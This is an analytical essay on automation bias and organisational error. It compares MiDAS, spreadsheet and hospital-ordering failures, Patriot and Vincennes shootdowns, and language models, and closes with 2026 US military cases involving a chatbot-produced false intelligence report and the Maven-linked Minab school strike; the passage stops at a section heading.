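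Neither figure measures how often MiDAS wrongly detected an overpayment. According to the agency, in most of the reversed cases the claimant had been overpaid but had not intended fraud. If so, MiDAS was much better at finding discrepancies than at identifying their cause. A false finding of fraud could still leave a claimant who had innocently received US$1,000 too much owing US$5,000. However, the agency was reviewing its own work and may have been reluctant to admit that an overpayment had never happened.

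In the table, the error rate for cases referred to investigators is about half the rate for the other cases. The investigators may have prevented some errors, but the agency did not refer cases to them at random, and the referred cases may have contained more real fraud. The federal court also noted that employees applied the same logic trees as the computer, which makes correlated errors likely.

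### Warnings about MiDAS

A consulting firm had advised the agency to have an examiner review the decisions MiDAS recommended, which would have made MiDAS a decision-support system. The agency did not adopt this review. It also introduced a new questionnaire that, against the firm's advice, did not tell claimants what would happen if they failed to answer. The firm had also recommended changing a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought the penalties were too harsh.

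One of the agency's lawyers testified that he had recommended against the fraud rules and that nobody had acted on his advice. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* also describes staff who handled the debts without asking whether they were valid. The bankruptcy unit had no procedure for checking a fraud finding. Collections employees told callers who disputed a finding to hang up and call another number, and the head of that unit had no power to stop a collection.

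The backlog of appeals peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to a state audit reported in FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). That August, the agency reviewed most of the fraud cases from the appeals system and confirmed fraud in only 8% of those it reviewed, Metro Times reports. The director turned off MiDAS's automatic fraud findings that month, after staff told her the system was finding fraud too often.

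In September 2015 the US Department of Labor told the agency's director that an automated system may not determine fraud. She replied that her staff had found no such limit in the regulations, although the agency had already abandoned the practice. The agency may have believed the practice was legal, since the director testified that automatic decisions of this kind were unprecedented, but admitting that it was illegal could also have strengthened the lawsuits against the agency.

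In one of those lawsuits, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, Judge Sutton (2023) ruled for two agency supervisors because the remaining plaintiffs had not shown that the supervisors violated clearly established law. The ruling reversed the lower court's decision to let the claims against them go to trial. The state settled a separate class action for US$20 million in 2022, according to Bridge Michigan, and the agency had already begun refunding US$20.8 million after its review.

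MiDAS made automatic fraud findings for less than two years, but it took another two years to finish reviewing them. By then the agency had taken wages and tax refunds that people may have needed at the time, and three of the five plaintiffs in the federal case had filed for bankruptcy, though not necessarily because of MiDAS. When the agency reconsidered one woman's case in October 2016, it posted her the new decision, but the letter came back undelivered.

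### How much was automation bias?

Automation bias can't explain most of Robodebt's errors, because they would have remained even if everybody who handled the output had weighed the evidence properly. An official who averaged the worker's A$26,000 correctly would still have produced a false debt, because the error was in the policy. Automation bias also can't explain why ministers and officials adopted that policy, since the system had not yet produced any output for them to trust.

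In Michigan, the rules required employees to find fraud when a claimant didn't reply, so an employee could make that finding without believing it was right. Some investigators may have deferred to the computer's fraud flag when they had a choice, but the published figures don't show how many. The collections staff more clearly relied on an earlier decision without checking it, though their managers had not asked them to check it.

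Automation bias fits Horizon best. An auditor or juror who believed the balance on the screen over a subpostmaster with an unblemished record may have made the same error as Skitka's students, who followed a computer aid when the gauges contradicted it. The juror's error was more excusable, because the records needed to check the balance were in Fujitsu's logs. Automation bias doesn't explain why the Post Office failed to tell convicted people about Clarke's advice. By 2013 the company had specific reasons to doubt its own evidence, and disclosing them threatened its past prosecutions and its reputation. Escalation of commitment may have made managers more willing to believe in Horizon, but that belief doesn't explain why the company hid evidence against it.

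These causes can reinforce each other. An organisation can conceal a fault more easily if judges, journalists and politicians already assume that computers are accurate. A department can also present an unlawful policy as routine data matching, and few people will ask how the computer matched the data. Outsiders' automation bias may therefore have prolonged errors that began for other reasons.

In all three systems, the burden of proof also fell on the people with the least information. Subpostmasters had to find faults in software they couldn't inspect, Australian workers had to produce old payslips, and Michigan claimants had to answer letters they might never have received. Under those rules, an unbiased official would still have convicted or charged many of them.

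The three cases are well known because they were such bad failures, so they can't show how often administrative systems fail like this or how many similar errors were too small to prompt an inquiry. The UK government has ordered an investigation into the software that some post offices used before Horizon, including a program called Capture. It has already paid more than £9 million in redress over Capture.

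## Spreadsheets, hospital ordering systems and air-defence displays compared with AI

Horizon, Robodebt and MiDAS harmed people who could not inspect how they worked. Spreadsheets, hospital ordering systems and air-defence displays have also contributed to serious mistakes, but their users were mostly trained professionals with some power to check or overrule what they displayed.

### Spreadsheet errors and how much they matter

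A spreadsheet calculates whatever its author's formulas specify, so most wrong results come from human error. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) combines 14 laboratory studies in which 967 people built spreadsheets alone. On average, 3.9% of their cells contained an error, which is close to programmers' error rate per line of code.

A small error rate adds up when one figure depends on many others. If each formula is wrong with probability *p*, Pryor (2008), in *Correctness is not enough*, gives the chance that a spreadsheet with *n* different formulas contains at least one error as:

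1 − (1 − p)^n

If each formula independently has a 3.9% chance of being wrong, a spreadsheet with 25 formulas has a 63% chance of containing at least one error, and one with 100 formulas has a 98% chance. Even if people made only a tenth as many mistakes, the chance with 100 formulas would still be 32%.

In the audits Panko cites, auditors found errors in 94% of 85 spreadsheets in actual use. *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) gives a lower figure, 24% of 367, but attributes it to older audits whose methods missed most errors. The more recent audits in the same set found errors in at least 86% of spreadsheets. Pryor warns that auditors differ on what counts as a significant error and may examine spreadsheets already suspected of having errors.

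Many of these errors are harmless. According to *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008), two senior spreadsheet auditors independently estimated that about 5% of spreadsheets contain a "show stopper". But the accounting firm KPMG audited 22 spreadsheets, counting only errors that would make a difference to decision-makers, and found them in 91%. The share of spreadsheets with serious errors could therefore be anywhere from about 5% to about 90%, depending on which errors count as serious.

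The same difficulty arises with a well-known spreadsheet error in economics. In 2010 Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that economies with public debt above 90% of GDP shrank by an average of 0.1% a year. Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013) found that a formula in the original spreadsheet had left out five countries. They estimated average growth of 2.2% instead, but the faulty formula explained only about 0.3 percentage points of the 2.3-point difference.

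Most of the difference came from which years Reinhart and Rogoff included and how they weighted them. New Zealand had one year in the high-debt group, with growth of −7.6%, and it counted as much as Britain's 19 years, which averaged 2.4%. The average for these two countries is −2.6% if each country counts equally and 1.9% if each year does. An auditor who checked every formula would have found the missing countries but might have accepted the weighting, because the spreadsheet applied it as intended.

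JPMorgan Chase made a spreadsheet error in a model of value at risk, an estimate of how much a trading portfolio might lose on a bad day. The bank's London traders adopted the model in early 2012 and lost about $6.2 billion that year. According to the bank's inquiry, one formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. If a rate rises from 4% to 6%, the correct result is 0.4 (2 / 5), but the spreadsheet would give 0.2 (2 / 10). This made the portfolio look less risky, though the inquiry couldn't determine by how much. The traders chose the positions, and their managers had other warnings, so the error probably made the loss more likely but didn't cause it alone.

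People are poor at finding errors in spreadsheets. Across nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants, Panko reports an average detection rate of 60%. In one study he cites, experienced developers looked for 14 errors, and the detection rate was below 40% for half of them. Panko recommends inspection by teams, as in software development, but says that few companies do nearly enough testing. He thinks this is because people remember the errors they fixed and never learn about the ones they missed.

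### How hospitals introduced computerised ordering

With computerised physician order entry, doctors type prescriptions and other instructions into a computer instead of writing them by hand. This prevents errors caused by bad handwriting but can create others. A 2005 study by Ross Koppel and colleagues identified 22 types of medication error that the ordering system at a Philadelphia teaching hospital made more likely. For example, the screen listed the pill sizes the pharmacy stocked, and some doctors mistook the smallest for the normal minimum dose. A doctor might also have to open 20 screens to see all of one patient's drugs.

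Koppel and colleagues used interviews, observation and a survey. They did not count how many patients received the wrong drug or compare the ordering system with paper orders, so they could explain how the system led to errors but not whether it increased the total number of errors.

Han and colleagues reported a more alarming result the same year in *Impact of computerized physician order entry (CPOE) system on the outcome*. Mortality among children transferred to the Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh rose from 2.8% to 6.6% in the five months after the hospital introduced computerised ordering. Of the 548 children who arrived after the change, 36 died, compared with about 15 expected at the earlier rate.

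The hospital had switched to the new system in six days. Previously, staff could order drugs while a critically ill child was on the way, but the new system did not accept orders until the child had arrived and been registered. The hospital also moved drugs out of the intensive care unit to a central pharmacy. Automation bias does not explain the resulting delays, because nobody was following wrong advice.

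After studying what had happened in Pittsburgh, a children's hospital in Seattle installed software from the same supplier and prepared standard sets of intensive-care orders in advance. Del Beccaro and colleagues found that mortality there fell from 4.2% to 3.5%, which could easily be due to chance. In another children's unit, Keene and colleagues found no significant change after adjusting for differences between patients, but their confidence interval ran from a fall of about two-thirds in the odds of death to a rise of more than half. These studies do not rule out harm, though a doubling of mortality as in Pittsburgh looks unlikely.

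Other hospitals benefited from computerised ordering. A children's hospital at Stanford reported in 2010 that its mortality rate was 20% lower after it introduced such a system, although it had made other improvements over the same period. *Application of biomedical informatics to chronic pediatric diseases* describes a study in which errors in children's chemotherapy orders fell significantly. Shulman, Singer and colleagues (2005), in *Medication errors*, followed a London intensive care unit for 37 weeks after it stopped using handwritten prescriptions. Errors fell from 6.7% of prescriptions to 4.8%, and became less common as staff gained experience. But three of the computerised orders could have caused permanent harm or death if nurses had carried them out.

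How the hospitals introduced the software could plausibly explain the different results, but nobody randomly assigned them to a fast or slow introduction. Seattle's study included all intensive-care patients, while Pittsburgh's included only transferred children. Pittsburgh's study also compared 13 months before the introduction with five months after it, so seasonal illness may have affected the result. The studies do at least show that hospitals can buy the same software and have different outcomes, and that results from the first few months are a poor guide to later ones.

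### The Patriot shootdowns

The US Army's Patriot system tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them and launches interceptors. It needs an operator's authorisation to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator intervenes. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen.

In 2003, a US Patriot air-defence system classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and its crew shot the jet down. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, according to a British inquiry cited in *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reported that the Army had trained operators to "trust the system's software". The crew made a commission error, meaning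 they acted on incorrect output from the system, but the error followed from their training.

The F/A-18 case is less straightforward. Hawley (2017) recounts in *Patriot Wars* that after the first shootdown, commanders kept launchers on standby so that somebody could check again before firing. When radar interference produced a false missile track, an officer ordered a battery to bring its launchers to ready. He wanted only to prepare and did not realise that his order would lead to firing. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as a launcher was ready. The interceptor found no missile and hit the F/A-18 instead. Hawley, a psychologist who worked on Patriot for over 35 years, thinks the officer either did not know about the automatic mode or forgot it under pressure.

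Patriot crews engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and the Defense Science Board judged eight of the interceptions successful and the ninth probably successful. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same month, so the two shootdowns amounted to only about one in 20,000 flights. But the crews fired on just 11 targets in total, and two of those (18%) were friendly aircraft. As with Horizon's shortfalls, the error rate was far higher among the alarms than overall.

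### The Vincennes and the climbing airliner

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues present this as an example of algorithm aversion. In their account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected its output.

According to the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), Aegis could not identify types of aircraft and left that decision to people. A crew member identified the airliner as an Iranian F-14 fighter after his equipment picked up a military identification signal. The signal probably came from a plane on the ground at the airport where the airliner was taking off. Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes the mistake to an operator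 who matched the signal to the airliner.

The crew did misreport one thing that Aegis had right, the airliner's change in altitude. The ship's recordings show the airliner climbing steadily to nearly 13,000 feet, but a petty officer repeatedly reported that it was descending, as an attacking fighter might. The officer who passed this on to the captain could have checked the altitude on the console in front of him. He testified that he had no reason to doubt men he knew to be reliable, so his error looks more like too much trust in colleagues than distrust of a machine.

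It is not clear why the petty officer misread the altitude. The investigation suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which people who expect an attack distort the evidence to fit that expectation. *Machine Failing* presents information overload and awkward displays as the more likely explanation. The large screens in front of the captain did not show altitude, and the consoles showed only the current altitude, so operators had to compare readings in their heads to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. Matt Jaffe, an engineer who worked on Aegis in the 1970s, had argued with his boss for an indicator that would show this directly. Aegis may also have transferred the airliner's original track number to a distant American aircraft, in which case anyone who asked for the old number would have received the wrong plane's altitude.

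It is also unclear how much the mistake mattered. The head of US Central Command, General Crist, thought the final report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff doubted that it determined the captain's decision to fire, because an unidentified aircraft was already flying towards the ship and had not answered warnings, and the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats. The ship fired about seven minutes after first detecting the airliner.

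The Patriot crews acted on a machine's wrong classification, while the *Vincennes* crew made their own wrong classification and then misread correct data. In both cases, the crews had very little time, and the information that would have stopped them was hard to find on the display.

### How language models compare

The table compares these tools with a language model used through an ordinary chat window. The entries are generalisations, and an organisation can change some of them, for example by keeping a log of every answer.

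| | Spreadsheet | Hospital ordering system | Air-defence display | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the user inspect the working? | Yes, every formula | Partly: the order is visible, but the rules behind a warning may not be | Sensor readings yes, but the classification rules hardly at all in the time available | The user can read an explanation, but cannot trace how the model produced the answer |
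| Are errors repeatable? | Yes, with the same inputs | Mostly | Sometimes, if the same rare mix of signals recurs | Often not: the answer may change with the wording or on a second attempt |
| How wide is the range of tasks? | Wide, but mostly calculation | Narrow | Very narrow | Very wide |
| How convincing is a wrong answer? | It looks exactly like a right one | It may look like a standard dose | It is a label or symbol that the user has minutes or seconds to question | It is fluent and often comes with reasons |
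| How fast does the tool change? | The program changes slowly, but users can edit a file at any time | Over months or years | Over years | The supplier may replace the model several times a year |
| Who finds faults? | The author, or an auditor if somebody hires one | Pharmacists, nurses and researchers | Testers, crews and accident investigators | Suppliers, outside testers and users who know the subject |

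Being able to inspect a tool's working gives less protection against errors than it seems to. Anybody can look at the formulas in a spreadsheet, but most people don't, and those who do miss many of the errors. The formulas still give an auditor something definite to check. If a clerk asks a language model to calculate a claimant's benefit, she gets a figure and an explanation that may not describe how the model reached it. If she asks it to write a formula instead, a colleague can test the formula on old cases and reuse it. The model may make the same mistake either way, but a mistake in the formula is easier to catch.

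Repeatable errors do more damage at first but are easier to correct. Suppose all 50 of the benefits office's wrong recommendations come from one faulty rule about people with two jobs. If the office properly checks 60 random files for £600, it has a 91% chance of catching at least one wrong recommendation (1 − 0.96⁶⁰). It can then fix the rule and search for everybody else with two jobs. If the 50 errors have nothing in common, the same check finds 2.4 of them on average, and those don't help the office find the rest.

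Language models are between these two cases. They have consistent weaknesses, some of which different models share, but a clerk may not be able to reproduce a particular mistake. One reason may be Okumura's finding that a model's caution changes with the purpose of the question, so a tester who asks careful questions may never see the answers that a hurried manager gets.

A wrong answer from a language model may also persuade people in a way that a wrong spreadsheet total can't, because the total comes with no reason to believe it. A chatbot can produce a reason for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one, as it did for the participants in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments.

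### Will organisations adapt as they did before?

One view is that AI is another fallible tool, and that organisations will learn to use it as they learned to use the others. Some evidence supports this. People accepted wrong advice from a simple flight-simulator aid in the 1990s much as they accept it from chatbots now, so the psychology is not new. Seattle's hospital ordering system avoided the problems seen in Pittsburgh. Stein observes in *When the Machine Is Usually Right* that drivers once followed satellite navigation into lakes, but the maps then improved and people learned when to question them. Recent medical evidence is also encouraging where hospitals measure results carefully. In the Swedish MASAI trial, AI support reduced the readers' workload without an apparent increase in missed cancers.

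However, earlier organisations often adapted slowly, and only after people had died. In 1992, Hawley wrote a paper warning the Army about the risks of relying on Patriot's automatic mode, and the shootdowns eleven years later happened much as he had feared. Training exercises had also shown that the friend-or-foe signals performed poorly, and the Defense Science Board said it was puzzled that nobody had fixed the problem.

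Afterwards, the Army accepted that the system could be wrong, added oversight to its firing decisions and taught trainees to question classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script, and that training was still too short. In December 2024 a US Navy ship mistook an American Super Hornet for a Houthi missile and shot it down over the Red Sea, according to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*. Both pilots survived.

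Spreadsheet users have adapted even less, although researchers have published similar error rates for decades. This is plausibly because people have to investigate a crashed aircraft or a rise in deaths, but usually miss a wrong total. If so, organisations will adapt to AI fastest where its failures are obvious and somebody is responsible for counting them.

The opposing view is that AI is too fast and too general for this kind of learning. Kahn and colleagues cite a study of the Maven Smart System, which American forces use to identify targets. The system enabled 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000 staff. They also cite reporting that in the 2026 war with Iran, the system gave commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days to reach them.

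The *Vincennes* and Patriot crews had only minutes because an aircraft or missile appeared to be approaching, so speed alone does not make AI new. AI can put similar time pressure on work that used to take days, including work where there is no approaching threat and the organisation could wait. People then have less time to notice mistakes before the organisation commits to a decision, and with 20 people where there used to be 2,000, there are also fewer people to notice them.

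Stein's main concern is that AI lets people attempt tasks they can't judge, so they may get no sign that anything has gone wrong. He argues that automation bias used to affect mostly experts, who could often recognise an implausible answer. He presents no new data, and he credits ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM as co-writers. He may also overestimate experts, since the radiologists in the mammography experiment had the relevant skills and still followed wrong suggestions. But even a doctor who is good at judging a diagnosis may use the same chatbot for a contract or a tax question, where she is a beginner.

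Organisations also find it harder to learn from experience with AI because they use it for many kinds of task and it changes quickly. Suppose the benefits office replaces its tool with a language model, checks 20 random files a month and catches 80% of the errors in them. If 5% of files contain an error, it will find an average of 2.4 errors in three months. If clerks use the model for four kinds of case, that is an average of 0.6 errors per kind. If the supplier then releases a new version, the office can't be sure that even these few findings still apply.

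Rapid change can be useful too. *Machine Failing* blames several military accidents partly on a development process in which users could comment only when it was too late to change the design. In 1991 an Iraqi missile killed 28 American soldiers in Saudi Arabia after a timing error in Patriot's software. Technical specialists knew about the error and had written a fix, but they gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it. An AI supplier could send a similar correction to every customer in a day, though it could also spread a new fault just as quickly.

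The experiments of 2025 and 2026 can't show how well organisations will adapt, because most lasted only hours or weeks and studied individuals. They do suggest that short training and brief experience are not enough, since neither 20 hours of training nor feedback after every case stopped clinicians from following wrong advice.

The argument that AI differs in kind from older decision-support systems is weak if it is based on how people respond to confident-sounding output. It is stronger if based on how organisations learn from mistakes, though that also depends on how they use the tool. A benefits office that gives a language model one task, keeps the same version and records the results can learn about its faults much as a hospital learns about its ordering system. When a clerk privately asks a chatbot about whatever puzzles her, the office is less able to learn about its faults, as with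 a spreadsheet that nobody audits.

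## Two American military errors in the 2026 war with Iran

The United States began its air and missile campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. On the first day, two American missiles hit a school in the town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. That spring, American forces also prepared to board a Chinese ship because of an intelligence report that an analyst had produced with a chatbot, but officials found the mistake and cancelled the operation. Most of the evidence about both cases comes from officials who spoke to journalists anonymously, and many later articles repeat the same few accounts.

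### The Chinese ship

In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported for CNN that a document circulating across the US military had caused alarm. The document described a Chinese ship in the Middle East carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, a detailed summary of CNN's story, traces the mistake to an analyst at Special Operations Command. The analyst had intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest and asked a chatbot to assess it. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and similar data) and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

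Commanders treated the report as accurate. Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* reports that four people told CNN the military moved to intercept the ship. Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two sources said aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation was to start, officials looked more closely at the intelligence, learned that a chatbot had helped produce it and found the error. The ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

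The claim that the report "almost started a war" comes from one unnamed source. A boarding could have led to shooting or ended in a diplomatic protest. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN, which could not establish what the cargo was or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The Times of Israel's *US nearly raided Chinese ship after AI falsely flagged ‘nuclear’ cargo* adds that the cargo was supposedly going to Iran. That detail is doubtful, because The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN did not specify a destination.

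The credibility of a finding like this depends heavily on why the analyst asked about the ship. Suppose a chatbot always recognises nuclear weapons components but also wrongly reports them on one in 1,000 ships that don't carry them. If one ship in 10,000 carries such components, the chatbot will raise about 11 alarms for every 10,000 ships, and 10 of them will be false. If analysts ask only about suspicious ships, and one in 100 of those carries the components, about 91% of the alarms will be true. A commander who reads the finished report can't tell which case applies unless it explains why the analyst picked that ship and how they identified the cargo.

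### Maven's role in targeting

The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, is the Pentagon's main software for choosing and planning strikes. It began in 2017 as a project to search drone footage for militants' hideouts. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), it now combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. It can also suggest which unit should attack a target, with which weapons and from which direction. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March that it replaced "eight or nine systems" that commanders used to consult.

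Language models joined this system in late 2024, when Palantir's software gained access to Anthropic's Claude. Klare writes that commanders could then generate lists of targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, rank them by importance, and get new lists minutes after a strike. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, gives Claude a smaller part, scanning and summarising documents. (The military has since barred Anthropic, which refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and turned to OpenAI and other companies.)

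Maven is a decision-support system in the strict sense, because officers are supposed to review every target before anybody orders a strike. By the White House's count, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day, including over 1,000 in the first 24 hours. Even if 99.9% of the records behind those first 1,000 targets had been correct, one would have been wrong on average. That error rate would be tiny for a benefits office, which can usually restore a payment it stopped wrongly, but a strike cannot be undone.

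### How the school stayed on the target list

The fullest account of the Minab strike is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, which relies on unnamed officials directly involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation. They described a series of small failures, beginning with an old record.

The school stood on land that was once part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force. Commercial satellite images show that new walls and entrances had separated the school from the compound by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. This is the best-supported part of the account, because anyone can buy the images and check. The American database that informs targeting still classified the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

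Bloomberg reported in June 2026 that an American intelligence analyst noticed changes to the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* treats the missed note and the unconnected systems as the two central failures. Its headline states that the note identified a school, whereas the Los Angeles Times mentions only remarks about changes to the site. The difference matters because a targeting officer who read a note such as "new wall on the north side" might reasonably have left the site on the list.

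Such isolated records are apparently common. CSET's *Beyond Targeting*, a study of military decision-support systems, found that much of the data these systems need is held only by individual units, often in presentation slides or spreadsheets that no other unit uses.

The next failure was the timetable. In the last days of February, according to the officials, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming assault that would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, which left less time to settle the targets. The Revolutionary Guard's naval division was high on the list. Maven received the Minab site, with its old classification, along with other potential targets, and the site was among those recommended for the first day. Preparing such lists had taken staff hours in earlier conflicts, but with Maven much of the work took several minutes.

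There were also fewer people to object. After an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon built up teams that map where civilians live and work and suggest less dangerous ways to strike. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, cut these teams by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people, according to people with direct knowledge. The team at Central Command (Centcom), which ran the war, went from ten people to one. None of the remaining specialists reviewed the Minab site, partly because they were so few and partly because somebody had decided to leave them out of planning. Such reviews were not compulsory but had become routine.

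The officials could not say whether a review would have saved the school. Invented figures can illustrate how the cuts and the timetable may have worked together. If rechecking one site against recent images and public information takes two hours, rechecking 1,000 takes 2,000 hours. Ten people working ten hours a day would need 20 days, and one person would need 200. On these figures, even the old team could not have rechecked every target in the last few days of February. It could have rechecked them all with three weeks' notice, or used the few days it had to check sites near homes and schools first. One person would have had little chance of rechecking enough sites in either case.

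### Did people or AI cause the Minab strike?

In March, Albergotti reported for Semafor that people were to blame, citing former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign. These sources said the compound would have been a "deliberate target", which planners select long in advance, and had probably come from a list the military had compiled over decades. Analysts had missed changes in the satellite images and public information about the school, or had failed to add it to the database. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. Klare notes that unnamed officials had also told the New York Times that the error was "unlikely to have been the result of new technology".

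Albergotti goes further and argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because it can examine more images and documents than people can. By his account, human reviewers look at each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and if something seems odd they can request software that compares old and new images in fine detail. It is unclear whether anyone did so at Minab. If they had, the comparison might well have revealed the new walls. That is a good argument for using software to look for changes, but it doesn't show that the software the planners did use was harmless. A system that ranks targets from an old record will rank a school as highly as a barracks if the record still lists it as one.

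The Los Angeles Times's account is closer to this than the headlines suggest, since its sources also start with an outdated human record. They add that some Centcom personnel relied too heavily on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence about a target. These officials did not know why people expected this.

A Palantir spokesperson told the Los Angeles Times that the company was not responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike. Two people familiar with the company's contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data. They also said that users often come to understand such tools differently from what the contract specifies.

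Both the denial and the criticism can be true. If Maven was never supposed to detect old records, it did not malfunction, but staff who believed that it detected them would still have checked less carefully themselves. One person familiar with the work said that after the strike Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, and that it has already caught some. The addition suggests that the check was technically feasible, but it doesn't prove that the company was at fault before, since firms often improve products that worked as specified.

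The later account deserves more weight on why nobody caught the error, because its sources had worked on the investigation, while Albergotti wrote less than three weeks after the strike. But the officials who described the investigation disclosed only part of it, and some may have wanted to draw attention to the staff cuts. Nobody outside the government can compare what they said with the evidence they saw.

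### The UN's findings and the Pentagon's unpublished report

The UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran judged the strike more harshly than the anonymous American officials did, finding reasonable grounds to conclude that this attack and another American attack on the same day amounted to war crimes. According to the Los Angeles Times, the mission said the United States had failed in its obligation to make every feasible effort to check what it was hitting, and that this failure "went beyond negligence".

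"Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard of proof than a criminal court requires, and the mission was not trying any individual. Its reasoning applies whether the fault lay with a person, a database or Maven, because the attacker had a duty to check for walls, play markings and business listings if anyone who looked could have found them. The Defense Department declined to comment on the mission's report.

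The Pentagon's investigation began in March. By early that month, a preliminary review had found that the United States was probably responsible, but the government had not publicly accepted responsibility when the UN mission reported. Officials said the full report had been nearly complete for several months. In October, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, reported that Hegseth's advisers had told some staff it would not be released until after the congressional elections at the earliest. Officially, the Pentagon said the investigation was still going on.

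No news of the final Minab report's release had appeared by early December 2026. (The Army report described in CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* concerns an attack in Kuwait that killed six American soldiers on 1 March.) A defence bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give the Minab report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. That deadline would have little effect if the Pentagon could keep describing the investigation as incomplete. The Senate's draft would also compel the report's release.

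### Which parts were automation bias?

Some failures in the two cases happened before anybody had an automated recommendation to follow, and others came from decisions about time and staff:

| What went wrong | Likely cause | Part played by automation bias |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot misidentified the cargo | Faulty tool | None |
| The analyst accepted its answer | Automation bias, haste or lack of specialist knowledge | Possibly large |
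| Commanders believed the report | Trust in a familiar format that hid the source | Little, if they did not know about the chatbot |
| The database listed the school as a military site | Bad data | None |
| Staff expected Maven to flag old records | Wrong belief about the tool | Possibly large |
| Planners had little time and few civilian-harm specialists | Command decisions | None |

The analyst appears to have made a textbook commission error, but CNN's sources did not describe what the analyst checked, or whether anything in the manifest contradicted the chatbot. Determining whether a substance or machine part belongs in a weapons programme can require a specialist, so the answer may have been difficult to verify. Veteran intelligence officials also told CNN that AI increases the pressure on analysts to produce reports quickly, and that younger analysts may be more willing to trust it.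 The evidence would be the same whether the analyst never doubted the chatbot's answer or suspected it was wrong but had too little time to check.

The commanders made a different mistake: they apparently thought they were reading a colleague's assessment, so they trusted the intelligence service and its standard report. The analyst's second use of AI had hidden where the finding came from, much as the benefits clerk's wording hid the tool's doubtful match. Nothing in the accounts suggests that the formatting added a false statement, but it made a chatbot's guess look like any other finding. Formatting could also disguise an analyst's own guess, though an analyst who has to write up the evidence by hand might notice how weak it is.

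At Minab, automation bias could have contributed mainly through an omission error, if staff took the lack of a warning from Maven to mean that the record was current. The benefits office's numbers can be adapted to show how much a false belief about a tool can matter. Suppose 50 of its 1,000 records are out of date, and the clerks believe that the tool flags 80% of such records and no others. They will then put the chance that an unflagged record is out of date at about 1% (10 / 960). If the tool never checks for old records, the chance is 5%. The clerks may reason correctly from their belief about the tool and still underestimate the risk by a factor of about five.

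Students in Skitka's study made more omission errors when they felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges, and something similar may have happened at Centcom. If superiors or trainers had told staff that Maven would catch old records, much as the Army once trained Patriot crews to trust their software, "bias" may not be the right word. With Palantir's new function, Maven could catch some of these records, but nobody has published how many errors the function misses, and people who know it exists may check even less carefully than before.

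Bad data was the more basic cause of the strike. Military experts told Albergotti that planners would have removed the site from the list if anybody had identified it as a school. If the 2019 note had reached the database and prompted somebody to look again, planners would probably have spared the school despite the short timetable, the staff cuts and any amount of trust in Maven. Without Maven, planners would still have started from the same wrong record, though they might have struck fewer sites on the first day or spent long enough on each to notice the walls.

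Command pressure made the wrong record more dangerous. The planners had more time than an air-defence crew that thinks a missile is approaching, because a deliberate target doesn't move and the compound had presumably been on the list for years. The administration chose the date and size of the attack. Commanders can have good reasons for surprise and speed, since a slower campaign might have given Iran time to kill more people on the other side. But those reasons don't explain why nobody rechecked the list before February, or why the specialists who might have done so had lost most of their colleagues.

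### Why officials stopped one error and not the other

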